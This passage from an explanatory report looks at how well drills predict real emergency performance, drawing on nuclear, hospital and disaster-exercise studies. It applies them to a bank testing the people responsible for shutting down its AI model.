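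The timing of the drills matters even more. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of all hours. If the bank passes twelve drills in office hours and faults are equally likely at any time, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 81%, because perhaps nobody answers outside those hours. This is a realistic concern, since only 3% of doctors responded at night at the hospital near Paris.

### Stakes that a test cannot reproduce

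In a drill, the head of complaints can order a stop without worrying that she will lose her job over the cost. In a real incident, she may wait for more evidence because a false alarm would embarrass her, or because a director is asking when the service will be back. Shock can also impair her judgement. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warns that startled or surprised pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Simulators reproduce only part of this. In a simulator study by Landman and colleagues, pilots did not report significantly more anxiety when a stall surprised them, and the researchers caution that the stress of a real emergency could affect pilots much more.

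Some of the five conditions depend less on stakes than others. For example, a drill can reveal a wrong phone number as well as an emergency can. Answerability is the hardest to test because answering for an outcome includes facing possible consequences. The head of complaints can safely admit in a mock hearing that she ignored a warning, but the same admission to a real court or regulator could lead to her dismissal or prosecution, and her lawyer might advise her to say as little as possible. Officials in the Robodebt scheme misled a real watchdog, which they would have had no reason to do in an exercise.

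The bank can make the test somewhat more realistic by using a real forum and a real event. For example, the head of complaints could explain to the board's audit committee why the last shutdown took 95 minutes, while the internal auditor checks her answers against the records. She would risk her reputation, but not imprisonment. Threatening to dismiss people who fail a drill would raise the stakes further, but it would also encourage them to hide faults.

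### Comparing exercises with real emergencies

Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, compared how long operators took in simulators and in real plants to make their first correct manual action after something went wrong. Experienced operators were generally faster and more consistent in the simulator. The researchers thought that real response times varied so much because real events happen in a wide variety of circumstances, which the simulated events did not reproduce.

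Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, report that experienced operators at boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in real events. They call such findings "suggestive, though certainly not conclusive". Plant logs often recorded times only to the nearest minute and may have been written up later. For less experienced operators at another type of reactor, the times were closer. Krois and Haas also note that people in a training simulator expect emergencies and so may notice the symptoms sooner.

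The bank can use the same ratio to check its safety margin, though it has no reason to assume that it applies to its managers. The owner took 12 minutes to decide in the shutdown drill. If she took six times as long in a real incident, the decision alone would take 72 minutes, more than twice its limit.

Evidence from hospitals is more encouraging about whether tests can distinguish strong teams from weak ones. In *Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results with in-situ simulation*, Ruangsomboon, Surabenjawongse and colleagues (2023) studied a Bangkok hospital that tests its units with a simulated cardiac arrest. Auditors bring a mannequin to the unit, start a scenario the staff have not seen, and score the response from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the 2015 scores with the results of 483 real cardiac arrests in the period before those tests.

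Each extra point was associated with 32% higher odds of restarting the patient's heart for at least 20 minutes. For a patient with a 65% chance, that would mean about 71%. Units with higher scores also gave the first electric shock sooner, though this result is based on only 55 patients. The link between scores and survival until the patient left hospital was not statistically significant. The arrests happened before the tests, so the scores reflected past performance and did not strictly predict future performance.

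Units that failed the test did not clearly improve afterwards, but that comparison covered only 16 arrests in five units. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* reports that after a children's cardiac unit began regular mock emergencies in 2015, staff gave adrenaline sooner in both simulated and real arrests, and more patients survived. Other changes in care may have contributed, and earlier studies in children's hospitals had mixed results.

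The Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017 gave researchers a rare chance to study a large emergency soon after an exercise. Health services in the city had held a tabletop exercise and a live one that March. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in the UK in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better trained than the others but did not rate their own response significantly higher.

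Twenty-four of the 28 people who had attended the live exercise said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop exercise. Some people had attended both. The hospitals also used a new plan for distributing casualties that was still in development, and one interviewee said they would not have done so without the confidence gained from the live exercise. These are the responders' own judgements, and nobody scored their performance independently. The comparison may understate the benefit, because people who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended them.

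None of these studies followed a named accountable person from a drill to an emergency. Companies could start to fill this gap with their own records. Whenever the bank stops its model because of a suspected fault, it can compare how long the stop took with the time in its latest drill. If real stops regularly take three times as long, the bank should tighten its pass marks.

### Surprise, variety, outside observers and retests

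Surprise makes a test more like an emergency. Unannounced mock emergencies on hospital wards bring out difficulties and emotions similar to those of a real one, according to *Assessment of the Quality of Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. The Bangkok hospital chose random dates but announced the period in advance and tested only during office hours. The bank's auditor could pick the date and hour at random from the whole quarter and tell only the person with the power to call off the drill.

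Varying the scenario makes it harder to pass by memorising a script. In Hydari and colleagues' study, clicking on one fake email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 11 percentage points when the two used identical persuasive tricks, but by about four when they shared none. An organisation that keeps reusing one scenario may learn mostly how people respond to that scenario. However, results are hard to compare when scenarios differ in difficulty. The Bangkok hospital prepared six to eight scenarios for each type of unit, had auditors try them out to check that they were equally difficult, and picked one at random.

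Outside observers have less reason than colleagues to overlook a mistake. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* describes an exercise at a rural hospital in Israel that evaluators from the national health department assessed. The hospital then used their findings to design its training. But outsiders can make staff more aware of being watched, and even trained observers can be inconsistent. In Bangkok, the share of units that passed fell from 86% in 2013 to 50% in 2019, although results for real patients did not get worse. Ruangsomboon and colleagues think inconsistent scoring may be part of the reason. The bank can reduce this problem by having observers record times and actions, which leave less room for opinion than a teamwork score.

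Repeating an exercise shows whether the changes made after the first one worked. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each held two exercises at least four months apart. After the first, three wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan. In the second, they completed 84% of the expected actions, up from 69%, and the average time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. The new plans probably helped, but the practice gained in the first exercise may have helped too.

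The bank can separate the two by changing the people as well as the scenario. Repeating the shutdown drill with the operator who lacked permission to suspend the live model would show only that she now has it. The bank could also run the drill on another night, with an operator who has never taken part, to see whether it fixed the permission for everyone who might be on duty.
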